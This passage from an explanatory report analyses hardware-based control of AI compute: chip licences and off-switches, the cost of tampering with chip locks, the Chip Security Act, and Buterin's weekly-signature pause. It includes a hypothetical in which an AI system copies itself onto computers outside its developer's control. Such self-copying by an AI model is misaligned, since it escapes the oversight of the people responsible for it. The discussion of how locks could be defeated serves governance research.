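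### What a holdout can extract

Russia could threaten to end the aid, and the Europeans could threaten to end the sanctions relief. How much such a threat is worth depends on what a lapse would cost each side. Let A be the cost of a lapse to the others and B the cost to the holdout. Renewal then saves them A + B between them. If they share that gain equally, as in the mathematician John Nash's standard solution to bargaining problems, the concession the holdout receives is

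(A + B)/2 − B = (A − B)/2.

If the others would lose 10 from a lapse and the holdout would lose 2, the holdout gets a concession worth 4. If the holdout would also lose 10, it gets nothing, although it has the same power to refuse. If it would gain 3 from a lapse, its loss, B, is −3 and the concession rises to 6.5. If it would gain more than 10, the others won't offer enough to persuade it to renew, and the measure ends.

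These numbers leave out much, including bluffing and miscalculation, but they help explain both cases. France, Britain and the United States could also have vetoed any renewal of Syrian aid, but they had nothing to gain by threatening to, because everybody knew they wanted the aid to continue. Russia minded a lapse much less, so the threat of a veto gave it far more bargaining power.

The Europeans would also have lost fairly little if relief for Iran ended, which made their threat believable. Iran still offered only a partial concession. One likely reason is that American sanctions had already damaged much of its trade since 2018, so renewed UN sanctions would do less harm than the clause's drafters had expected in 2015. Iran may also have thought that the Europeans would go ahead whatever it did.

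Each concession to Russia on Syrian aid secured only one renewal, and Russia could ask for another concession when that renewal expired. The terms it accepted in July 2020 did not stop it from demanding a shorter permission in 2022. Shorter permissions also create more occasions for bargaining. Halving a one-year permission for Syrian aid raises the number from one a year to two, and a weekly chip signature would create 52.

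Earlier concessions also became the starting point for later talks. The drafters tried and failed to reopen the Iraqi crossing in 2020 and 2021, and Britain and the United States failed to add two Turkish crossings in 2023.

The Europeans could use the snapback clause only once, so they could no longer threaten to use it after the sanctions returned. The clause was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, and a complaint made after about 18 September would have come too late. The Europeans also had reason to finish before October, when Russia would take over the Council's presidency. They could not credibly promise to wait unless the Council first agreed to extend the deadline.

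Other parties stop believing a holdout's threat to let a measure lapse when they think the lapse would hurt the holdout too much. They may also stop believing it because the holdout has always settled before. Letting a permission expire for a day or two, as happened in July 2020 and July 2022, can make the threat believable again with little loss, provided that the parties can easily renew the permission afterwards. A holdout that has been benefiting from renewals loses much more by ending the measure for good, because there will be no more of them. Russia's veto in 2023 ended its own leverage over the crossing. That leverage passed to Syria, and six months later the UN had to ask Damascus for an extension.

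## Chip licences and off-switches

A chip could enforce its own licence, because the circuits that do the computing would also check the permission, whereas UN sanctions rely on governments to enforce them. No AI chip on the market needs a regulator's signature to run, but engineers have published designs detailed enough to show how a licence would work from request to expiry.

### One licence from request to expiry

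Petrie calls the thousands of small circuits in the design *security blocks*. A renewal has five steps:

1. Each block generates a *nonce*, a random number that it will use only once.
2. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, about 10 kilobytes of data, and the owner sends them to the regulator.
3. If the regulator approves, it signs each nonce with a private key, a secret number that it keeps to itself. The signature is the licence.
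4. The owner passes the licences back to the chip. Each block checks its own with a public key that the manufacturer wired into the circuit. A public key can confirm a signature but cannot produce one, so taking the chip apart reveals no secret.
5. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance of operations. Once that runs out, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and the chip's results become useless.

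The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. A million chips with a thousand blocks each, licensed twice a day for five years, would use about 3.7 trillion nonces. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is about one in 10²⁶.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would fill only about half a percent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. But the blocks add ways for a chip to fail. A reactor of the kind described earlier trips only when two of its four channels agree, whereas one defective block can spoil a whole chip's work. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of a defect, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one defective block. In a data centre with 100,000 such chips, that would be about 1,000 chips. Petrie expects manufacturers to control this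 risk as they do for other circuits in their chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a gentler form of expiry than the one in Petrie's design. Under this proposal, from the research institute RAND, a chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence runs out. A site with 100,000 chips would then have the computing power of 1,000. That might let operators save their work, but it would also leave smaller AI systems running.

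The regulator's private key needs at least as much protection as the chips. A thief could use it to sign unlimited licences. If every copy were destroyed, the chips would stop when their current licences expired and never run again. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places to guard against loss, and requiring several independent parties to sign together to guard against theft. These precautions partly conflict, because a thief could steal any of the backups, and each additional required signer adds a key that could be lost. If there were three signers and all three had to sign, losing one signer's key and all its backups would permanently disable every chip.

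A public key wired into the chip is hard to tamper with, but also hard to change. If a government left the agreement, whoever replaced it as a key holder would need its old private key, and nobody could be sure that the departing government had not kept a copy.

### Limits by work, time and place

Petrie's blocks count work. A licence could also run out on a date, or depend on where the chip is.

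| Limit | When the chip stops | What the owner must be unable to do | Effect in a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done | After a set number of operations | Reset the count | Busy chips stop first |
| Clock time | On a set date | Slow or reset the clock | All chips stop at a known time |
| Location | When it cannot show that it is in a permitted area | Fake the location | None, if the chip is where it should be |

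A licence that limits work needs only a counter, whereas one that limits time needs a clock that the owner cannot alter. But a regulator who licenses work does not know when the chips will stop. Permission for a week's work at full speed lasts two weeks on a chip that is busy half the time, and an owner who expected a refusal could leave some chips switched on but idle to save their allowance. An expiry date is better for a pause in which everyone is supposed to stop together. A licence could include both limits and expire when either is reached.

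To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a signal and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. A slow reply proves very little, since the chip might be far away or the network might be busy. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than a million dollars to set up and run for several years.

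A location check can report where a chip is without affecting whether it runs. It becomes an off-switch only if the chip stops when the check fails, which some researchers call *region locking*. The chip would then also stop if the check got no answer, so a broken connection would stop a chip even in a permitted location.

### Approving a run and renewing a chip

The shared "start switch" that Sastry and colleagues proposed is authority to enable, because it applies only to a large training run that has not begun. A periodic licence is renewable permission. People often discuss the two together because both use signatures.

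Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, of which 60,000 serve customers and 40,000 are free for a new training run. Three governments must all agree, and one refuses. Under the start switch, the run does not begin, and the owner can give the 40,000 chips other work. Under a periodic licence for the whole site, all 100,000 chips stop. If that government instead agrees at first and changes its mind a month into the run, it can stop the run under the licence by refusing to renew, but not under the start switch, because it has already given its only signature and cannot withdraw it.

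The start switch interferes less with ordinary work than a periodic licence does, but it is harder to build. A periodic licence needs only a counter or a clock, while a start switch has to distinguish large training runs from everything else that chips do. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. That accuracy would be too low to control a switch. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 jobs are large training runs, and the software misjudges 5 percent of them and 5 percent of other jobs. It would correctly flag nine or ten training runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs, so more than four-fifths of the jobs it blocked would not be large training runs. No one has systematically tested such software against owners who disguise their work.

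A start switch also does nothing about models that are already trained. Developers can make a trained model more capable by giving it more computing power when it runs, and Ansari found almost no research on using hardware to control this.

Designers could combine both kinds of authority by having the holders approve a training run in instalments, so that they could stop it midway. But a holdout would gain power as the run went on. Suppose a finished model will be worth $150 million, a partly trained one is worth nothing, and the computing is approved in ten instalments costing $10 million each. A refusal before the first instalment costs the developer $50 million in lost profit. A refusal before the last costs $140 million, because the developer has already spent $90 million and needs only $10 million more to finish. By the bargaining formula used for the Security Council, a holder who would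 lose nothing by refusing could get concessions worth $25 million at the start and $70 million at the end.

### What engineers have built

Ansari's review, published in April 2026, assessed 20 ways to govern AI through hardware. The methods governments can already use rely mostly on records, inspections and ordinary company controls. Methods that would enforce permission inside the chip are much less advanced.

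| Method | Ansari's rating | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company cuts off a customer | Usable now | Companies already do this |
| Software checks a chip's location | Near term | Chips with security features that could support it |
| The chip counts its own operations for a regulator | Needs research and development | Counters that owners can reach, built for finding faults |
| Embedded off-switch | Needs research and development | A published circuit design |
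| Guarantee processor | Needs research and development | A published design |
| Several parties jointly approve training runs | Speculative | No prototype |

In 2025, Petrie and colleagues proposed *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, which centre on a guarantee processor. This second processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, and everything entering or leaving the chip passes through it. It could therefore enforce more detailed rules than Petrie's blocks, such as a cap on the total computing that goes into one model, and give outsiders a record showing that the owner followed those rules.

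One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of circuits spread across a chip, but an attacker who gets through it defeats the whole system. Nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through a second processor. The designers were confident that some version would work, although they expected early ones to be less secure and thought strong physical protection could take several years.

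When Ansari's review appeared, nobody had manufactured either design or tested it against a physical attack. Existing chips already have some of the parts. The H100 has secret keys fused into it at the factory, runs only software with a valid signature, and can prove its configuration to a remote computer. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. These products show that licensing works with customers who cooperate, but the H100's protections do not defend it against physical attack, according to the RAND researchers whom Ansari cites.

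Ansari uses estimates from Onni Aarne and colleagues, who thought that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If the work had begun in April 2026, enough chips would have the controls by some point between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari expects the few countries that dominate chipmaking to lose that dominance between about 2032 and 2036, after which they could no longer require the whole industry to add locks. AI tools may shorten the design work, but owners will still take years to replace their chips.

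Shared control also needs a rule for when a required signatory does not respond, and better circuits will not provide one. Ansari lists this as an open question. The designers could count silence as a refusal, count it as consent after a delay, or let a substitute sign.

Treating silence as refusal is reasonable for a start switch, because the result is usually just a late training run. Under a site-wide weekly licence, the same rule stops every chip at the site if one office is closed or its computers are down. Counting silence as consent avoids this but gives the owner a reason to cut off a signatory who is likely to object. American missile crews face a similar danger, because one crew's launch vote takes effect after a delay if the others are silent. A substitute signatory avoids both problems, provided somebody can establish that the first cannot be reached. British submarine commanders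 must make a similar judgement before opening the prime minister's letter, but they have time to make it carefully.

### The owner's reason to tamper

Soldiers guard a nuclear warhead, and in peacetime none of them has much to gain by bypassing its lock. An AI chip is in its owner's building, where the owner's engineers work, and the owner loses money every hour the chip is off. If each chip earns $2 an hour, shutting down a site with 100,000 chips for a week loses the owner about $34 million.

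The closest nuclear case is Ukraine, which had physical control of Soviet warheads and time to work on them. A chip owner would have both, plus thousands of identical chips to practise on, and could test an attempt by seeing whether the chip ran. But the regulator does not need the lock to last as long, because a warhead remains dangerous for decades while newer chips overtake an AI chip within a few years. A lock that lasts two years protects much of the chip's useful life.

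The most important question is whether an attacker who has unlocked one chip can cheaply unlock the rest. Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret project that has about $1 billion to unlock at least 10,000 chips, or at most about $100,000 per chip. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, smugglers took an estimated 140,000 AI chips worth $5–7 billion into China in 2024, which is roughly $36,000 to $50,000 per chip. Anyone who could buy smuggled chips without locks at those prices would have little reason to spend $100,000 unlocking each chip. But if the same $1 billion bought a technique that worked on a million chips, the cost would be only $1,000 per chip. Petrie uses thousands of separate blocks to force an attacker to repeat the work on every chip.

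Ansari doubts that Petrie's small blocks have room for all the protection they would need, and argues that no lock has to be perfect. Against companies and criminals, tampering has to cost more than obeying. Governments have the resources to break into individual chips, but not thousands of them, so the greater danger is that a government secretly alters the design or the factory's output and weakens every chip at once. Ansari therefore wants any tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find later, as they do under nuclear agreements.

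That standard is sensible for a treaty that runs for decades but less useful for an urgent pause, because a government that broke the locks on its chips could do months of forbidden work before an inspector opened one. Petrie and colleagues include a faster option, in which the chip destroys itself when it detects tampering. After a false alarm, however, the owner would lose a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars and whatever work it was doing.

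### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Supporters of compute controls often compare chips with uranium, and Sastry and colleagues devoted an appendix to the comparison. Both have peaceful and dangerous uses, are expensive to produce, can be counted, and come from a few suppliers. Critics have raised several objections.

Border detectors can pick up the radiation that uranium gives off, but they can't detect chips this way. Electronic location checks can partly make up for this, as long as the chip is switched on and connected.

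A second objection is that a thief can copy a trained AI model but not a stock of uranium. This is a serious problem for controls on training but less of one for chip locks, because the thief still needs hardware to run the copy. Chip locks help least with small models, which run on ordinary computers.

The amount of computing needed for a given ability also keeps falling. Developers can train a small model on the output of a large one, or improve an existing model with less than 1 percent of the computing that went into it. A limit that covers every dangerous system today would miss some dangerous systems later, and if it were lowered, it would apply to more and more harmless work.

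The researcher Milton Mueller goes further and argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, which nobody could control without controlling computers in general. Companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position and accepts that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. But the objection applies mainly to inspections that look for big buildings. A chip with a working lock still needs a licence when it is one of thousands scattered across the world.

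Ansari replies to the critics by citing Mauricio Baker, who argued in 2023 that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with an AI treaty need not be harder than the problems nuclear arms control has already handled. Michael Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that each offers lessons but none is a complete match for AI.

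Baker's reply is about checking, but an off-switch can also stop the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with the consent of the governments concerned. It has never been able to shut down a reactor remotely, and governments would probably not have accepted that power. Nuclear history therefore gives some support to international inspection of chips, but it offers no example of countries giving an international body a remote off-switch for their industry.

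### Chips already sold without locks

Locks on new chips would not affect chips already in use. Epoch AI has estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles about every ten months. If that continued, and every new chip had a lock from a certain day, the unlocked chips would provide half of the total computing power after ten months, a quarter after twenty, and less than 4 percent after four years.

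This is less reassuring than it looks for a pause that aims to cut most of the world's computing power, because the unlocked chips would still have all the computing power that existed on the day the rule began, apart from what wore out. Better algorithms would let their owners do more with those chips, which would also become more valuable because nobody could pause them.

Software could add weaker controls to some existing chips. Petrie earlier proposed a licence that used AI chips' existing security features as the quickest way to get an off-switch, but warned that a skilled physical attack might defeat it at a single point. Location checks are easier to add, and Nvidia already has a tool for them. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that it would require smaller AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool, which then monitored more than 100,000 chips (Martin, 2026,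 *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software can show that a chip has moved, but it cannot turn the chip off.

### Nvidia, China and the Chip Security Act

The dispute over kill switches became public through the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025 to help find American AI chips smuggled into China. That July, China's internet regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking when it summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, contained hidden controls. Nvidia denied that it did and soon adopted the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

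Pakistan had the same suspicion about American locks for its nuclear weapons, and China's is just as hard to disprove. Petrie suggests that outsiders take apart a sample of chips and compare them with the published design. This might satisfy a government that helped choose the samples, but a later software update could change a chip's behaviour without changing its circuits.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to resist, because foreign customers may avoid a product that another government can turn off. It also had a good security argument, since anyone who stole control of a universal off-switch could stop hospitals and banks as well as AI developers. The company has been much less firm about tracking. In March 2026 its trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker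 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) gave a different account from Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, who recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him, "yeah, of course we can do this," though they put nothing in writing.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us's tracking page for the bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main requirement: within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism need not be electronic. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) listed on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers among the possibilities. Rehman objects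 that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says it "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars interpreting the law as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This would prevent the Commerce Department from using the act to order off-switches, but it would not stop a company from installing one or Congress from requiring one in a later law. The committee's version also limits the department to techniques feasible on the day the act becomes law, which would by itself exclude circuits that nobody has manufactured.

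The text has kept changing. Huizenga's later proposal to add the measure to the annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, begins with a government assessment of possible mechanisms. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the final text was expected within days. Until it appears, nobody outside the negotiations can be sure it keeps the clause on kill switches.

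At a hearing the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott that computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The act would help the American government learn where such chips had gone. The government could then order owners under American jurisdiction to turn them off, but it would have no way to turn off those in Chinese data centres.

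## The weekly-signature proposal for pausing AI compute

In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin proposed requiring a weekly signature for AI chips to keep running. This could stop chips in any country, including China, as long as the manufacturer had built in the lock. He was answering critics of an essay from about a year earlier, which had urged people to develop protective technologies faster, such as vaccines and secure software, without giving central authorities more power. The critics argued that there might not be time for this, because human-level AI could be three years away and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) three years after that, so somebody would also have to slow the dangerous work down.

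In *d/acc*, Buterin's first proposal was legal liability, which would let anyone harmed by an AI system sue the people who used, offered or built it. He proposed the soft pause in case liability was too weak.

### The terms

Under Buterin's proposal, each piece of industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip and would keep running only if the chip received signatures from three major international bodies once a week. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. Buterin did not name them.

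Buterin's scheme would use the same signatures for every device. Anyone could copy the week's message from a website or broadcast it by radio, and a signing body could not approve one machine without approving all of them. Petrie's off-switch, by contrast, needs a separate licence for each small circuit, so a regulator can approve one chip and refuse another. To prevent last week's signatures from working for ever, Buterin's message would need a date and each machine would need a tamper-proof clock.

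Buterin also suggested that the machines could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. Without this requirement, a body could publicly refuse to sign but secretly give its signature to a friendly government, whose chips would then be the only ones running.

Buterin wanted the 90 to 99 percent cut to last one to two years. The pause is soft only because locked hardware would stop completely while computers without locks, including everyone's laptops, would keep running. A 90 percent cut therefore requires locked hardware to make up 90 percent of the world's compute. At the growth rate assumed earlier, reaching that share would take about two years and nine months from the day every new AI chip had a lock. Reaching the 99 percent share needed for a 99 percent cut would take five and a half years.

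Buterin expected anything a supercomputer can do to be possible on a laptop about five years later. If so, by the time a 99 percent cut was available, people would be able to do at home what had needed a supercomputer when the first locks went on sale. He accepted that liability and the pause were "only temporary stopgaps", and wanted them to allow time for better defences against hacking, engineered diseases and manipulation.

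### Buterin's reasons

Some of the reasons for locking the hardware concern the faults of rules based on training cost. SB 1047, a California bill, singled out models that cost more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, then trained a leading model for about $6 million, and developers were starting to spend more on running models and less on training them. A hardware lock limits computing power whatever the owner uses it for.

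Buterin also thought militaries were the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligence, and that governments would exempt their own armed forces from any safety law. Signatures that cover every device or none make such an exemption hard to arrange and treat countries equally. He contrasted this equal treatment with the view of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then make China accept a limit on its hardware.

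Limiting the lock to industrial hardware would keep kill switches out of people's laptops and spare small countries from harsh enforcement. Buterin expected strong resistance to extending the scheme to consumers, because going online every week would be a nuisance.

On this view, a pause would be worthwhile because a year in "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. Nobody can test that figure, and the signatures would not make governments work that way during the pause.

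Buterin claims that the power to pause would burden developers little while unused. This is right about day-to-day running, since collecting a public message costs almost nothing, but it is less convincing about planning. A thirteen-week training run would need 39 signatures, and a lender would want to know the chance that one would not arrive. A hospital might buy spare equipment without locks to guard against the same risk.

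The idea came up again in December 2025, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centres. Asianet Newsable reported Buterin's reply that it would be better to build an emergency "pause button" than to slow AI down immediately. The following March, Sanders's office presented a bill for such a moratorium in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. A ban on construction does less immediate damage than a refused signature because unbuilt data centres have no customers, but it leaves every existing chip running.

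### One refusal, day by day

Suppose the three bodies, A, B and C, sign every Monday at noon, and each set of signatures lasts until noon the following Monday. On Tuesday, A learns that an AI system has begun copying itself onto computers its developer does not control.

Signatory A decides not to sign again, but it cannot affect the chips that day because they already have signatures valid until Monday. The system therefore has almost six more days. Buterin argued that cutting compute by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide a "fast-paced battle" between people and a runaway AI. A battle that fast might be over before the signatures expired.

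More frequent signatures would shorten the delay. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Mark Nitzberg, the executive director of a Berkeley centre for AI safety research, suggests sending each data-centre chip a keep-alive message every minute. A refusal would then stop the chips almost at once, but so would a two-minute connection failure.

By Wednesday, A has to decide whether to announce its refusal or let everyone find out on Monday. An announcement gives hospitals and banks time to prepare, but it also warns whoever is running the dangerous system, who could copy it to unlocked hardware or use the remaining days to run every available chip at full power.

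Assume A makes the announcement. Over the next few days, developers save their half-trained models. A hospital that uses an AI model in a distant data centre to read scans looks for radiologists to read them, and a bank finds extra staff to check payments for fraud. Government departments discover which of their services run on the same hardware. All of them try to rent computers without locks, and prices rise sharply. The three bodies cannot reserve those computers for hospitals, because their signatures have no effect on computers without locks.

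At noon on Monday, B and C sign but A does not. The locked chips stop worldwide, including in A's own countries. At the $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier, the owners lose $48 million a day for every million chips, not counting their customers' losses.

From then on, A is under intense pressure. B and C can show that they signed, so everyone knows A is responsible for the stoppage, and A could end it within minutes by signing. A's budget presumably comes from governments that are losing money. A also has trouble proving it was right, because the disaster it feared has not happened.

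A will face the same choice every Monday after that. A one-year pause requires at least one body to refuse at 52 deadlines in a row, and a two-year pause requires about 104. Buterin's scheme makes it easy for one body to start a halt but does not help it sustain the halt.

### Starting again

A might also be unable to end the halt. If it spends two weeks examining the system, is satisfied and signs, the chips still stay off unless B and C sign too.

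B and C had both wanted the chips to keep running, but A's evidence may have alarmed them, or they may have noticed that a rival was losing more than they were. Either body would have been blamed for starting a halt, but now it can prolong A's halt by waiting, much as Japanese governors could once the reactors were off. The weekly signature began as renewable permission, but with the chips off it has become authority to enable, so each body can block the restart alone.

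Under the rule, a halt starts as soon as any of the three bodies wants one and lasts until all three want it to end. If A wants two weeks, B wants six months to write new regulations and C wants a year, the halt lasts a year unless C gives way. Buterin's figure of one to two years is therefore only a hope about how the bodies would behave. The halt could last nine days if A gave in, or five years if C did not.

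A restart would also be abrupt. Since the signatures cover all the chips, the bodies could not turn on the hospitals' chips first or leave out the developer whose system had caused the alarm. Before signing, they would have to rely on a government to deal with that developer by law. If factories somehow kept up their pace through a two-year halt, the chips waiting for a signature would have about five times the computing power of those that had stopped.

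In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how earlier treaties handled their own endings, covering several arms-control agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and environmental ones such as the Montreal Protocol. None specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end. They mainly dealt with states that wanted to leave early. Finke also warns that companies would work hard to satisfy any condition for lifting the limits, whatever its purpose, and that someone else might spend money to keep the limits after AI had become safe.

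Finke's own recommendation is to limit AI training for a fixed period. An organisation set up at the start of the period would say at the end what conditions would make further development safe. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest large AI data centre took to build.

That escape route works only if states do not hold the keys to each other's chips. Under the weekly-signature proposal, a government could leave the treaty, but its locked chips would still need all three signatures. This makes the pause harder to break, but it also gives governments a good reason not to join.

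The signatures could set a fixed end date for the halt. When A refused to sign for the current week, A, B and C could each publish a signature dated six months ahead, and the chips would start again on that date without another decision. Hospitals would know how long they had to manage, but none of the bodies could delay the restart, even if the danger remained.

### What the signatories would want

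In a normal year, an official at each body would approve the same message 52 times. After a few quiet years, somebody would probably write a program to do it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar licence and allows for automatic approval in normal conditions. Automation would prevent approvals from being missed because an official forgot or was on holiday. But to halt the chips in an emergency, officials would have to switch the program off, which is much more like giving a stop order than declining to sign.

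A body could also sign months of messages in advance, to avoid the weekly decision or to please a government. It would then have no power to halt until the last of those messages expired. Designers could prevent this by requiring each message to include a number that nobody could have known before that week, such as one from the latest entry on the blockchain. The same requirement would stop a body from signing now for a restart in six months, so designers would have to choose between this safeguard and the option to schedule a restart.

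Fear of blame may be a bigger obstacle than boredom. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even one that was trivial to build, because a shutdown hurts operations and competitiveness. Officials at an international body would not lose sales, but they could be blamed for halts that turned out to be unnecessary. Suppose that a warning has a one-in-twenty chance of being right, that a halt does 1 unit of harm and that the disaster would do 100. A halt is worthwhile because it avoids an expected loss of 5. Yet nineteen out of twenty such halts will turn out to have been unnecessary, and the one that prevents a disaster may leave little evidence that it did. By contrast, an official who signs shares the decision with two other bodies and will usually look sensible afterwards.

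If companies could claim damages for an unnecessary halt, the officials would be even more reluctant to halt AI compute. A body whose only task was to prevent AI disasters might be more willing to halt it, because the body would be blamed for a disaster but little affected by a halt. Under a 3-of-3 rule, one such body would be enough to make halts frequent.

Conditions written in advance would help with both problems. Nitzberg pointed out that people may have to decide before they have all the facts. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, said that companies without the right policies would have "no prayer in a kill switch system". Much the same is true of the three bodies. With a published rule to cite, a signatory could refuse more easily but would have more trouble explaining a refusal the rule did not cover.

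### One signature for every chip

A body might also refuse to sign for reasons unrelated to AI, such as to get money, a trade agreement or the release of a prisoner. The all-or-nothing rule makes this less attractive, because the holdout's own side loses the use of its chips too.

The bargaining formula from the Security Council cases gives a rough idea of how much the all-or-nothing rule reduces the concession a body can expect. The reduction is much larger for a body whose members use a lot of AI. Suppose other countries would lose 10 from a halt. A body that could stop their chips and spare its own members would lose nothing and could expect a concession worth 5. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a body whose members use a lot of AI might lose 8 itself, and the concession would fall to 1. If its members use little AI and would lose only 1, the concession would still be 4.5.

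The rule also increases the loss when a body refuses to sign for good reasons. In the first example, the total loss is 10 if the body spares its own members and 18 if it stops everyone. If the danger comes from one company, the bodies can either tolerate it or stop every locked chip in the world, and most of the time they would tolerate it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would let the authority refuse a licence to a particular chip or user, for instance after someone moved the chip to a forbidden country. Officials would use this power much more often than a global halt, and could also use it against a rival or a critic. Buterin's rule is safer in that respect, but it is useful only in an extreme emergency.

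People who wanted favours would seek them before the signature stage instead. A cloud company could lobby for a definition of "industrial-scale" that left out its equipment. An army could order chips without locks. The reward for an exemption would be large, because if 95 percent of the world's compute stopped and demand stayed the same, there would be about twenty times as much work for each remaining chip.

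Buterin would rely on random inspections to catch chips that lack the required mechanism. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated the technology for checking that new chips contain it as "low" in readiness, a grade they gave to methods without a working prototype. Until inspectors can do this reliably, "all or nothing" control applies only to chips that someone chose to fit with the mechanism.

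### Other designs for a global pause

Most of the other published designs try to stop dangerous training while letting ordinary computing continue. Under the "Compute Pause Button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues, a national regulator or treaty body would issue licences that limit each chip's work, much as in Petrie's design. The proposal also includes registers of chips, limits on their production and export, and a ban on training runs above a set amount of computing. An expert panel would lower that threshold as algorithms improved. A developer could try to get round the licences by dividing a large training run into many small ones, and Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that chip limits alone would not prevent this.

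Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. One of their plans, "Last-minute Wake-up", assumes that governments do nothing until AI has caused serious harm. Governments would then shut down the immediate danger and set up worldwide monitoring of compute, keeping chips off unless inspectors could verify the work they ran. Another plan would stop the factories that make advanced chips but leave existing chips alone. Rival governments could check this fairly easily, since the factories are few and hard to hide. As a last resort, one country might impose it alone.

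MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty that governments could introduce in stages. Its main restriction is a limit on the computing used to train a model. According to Finke, under the draft, ending the halt would be considered once there was an established consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence worked.

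AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, an agreement between the American and Chinese governments to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to the timetable in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume five years later.

| Design | Who decides | If nobody acts | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
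| Weekly signature | Three international bodies | Locked chips stop within a week | All three sign |
| Compute Pause Button | A regulator or treaty body | Each chip stops or slows when its licence runs out | The authority issues new licences, to some users or all |
| Last-minute Wake-up | Governments, after an emergency | Chips keep running | Governments allow work they can verify |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The member states | The limit on training remains | The members raise the limit |
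| Plan A | The American and Chinese governments at first | The pause follows its timetable | Frontier development restarts in 2040 |

If the members of MIRI's treaty disagree about raising the limit, developers have to wait, but hospitals can still use AI to read scans. Refusing to raise the limit therefore hurts fewer people and is easier to sustain for years. A failure of the Compute Pause Button could do wider harm. It is aimed at training, but if the authority stopped working altogether, every chip's licence would eventually expire.

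Like the start switch, a limit on training does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that governments would then also have to monitor the chips that run models. They would need either to detect forbidden work or to make sure that chips ran only approved models, and they would have to find even small clusters that could run a dangerous one. The weekly signature makes these steps unnecessary because it stops the chips without anyone needing to know what they are running.

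The weekly-signature proposal also protects better than Plan A against cheating during a long pause. Under Plan A, countries keep adding compute while the most advanced AI stays at the same level. A secret project with more chips can reach that level sooner. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates that a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up, but only 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Under the weekly-signature proposal, a secret project couldn't use locked chips awaiting a signature unless it could break the locks.

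Plan A resembles Buterin's scheme in that, according to the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, either country could destroy the other's compute if it was willing to lose its own. The essay objects that Plan A covers at length how the two governments would watch and threaten each other, but includes almost nothing about how they would make decisions together. Buterin's proposal has a clear voting rule but doesn't specify what the three bodies should consider before they vote.

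### Who would hold the power

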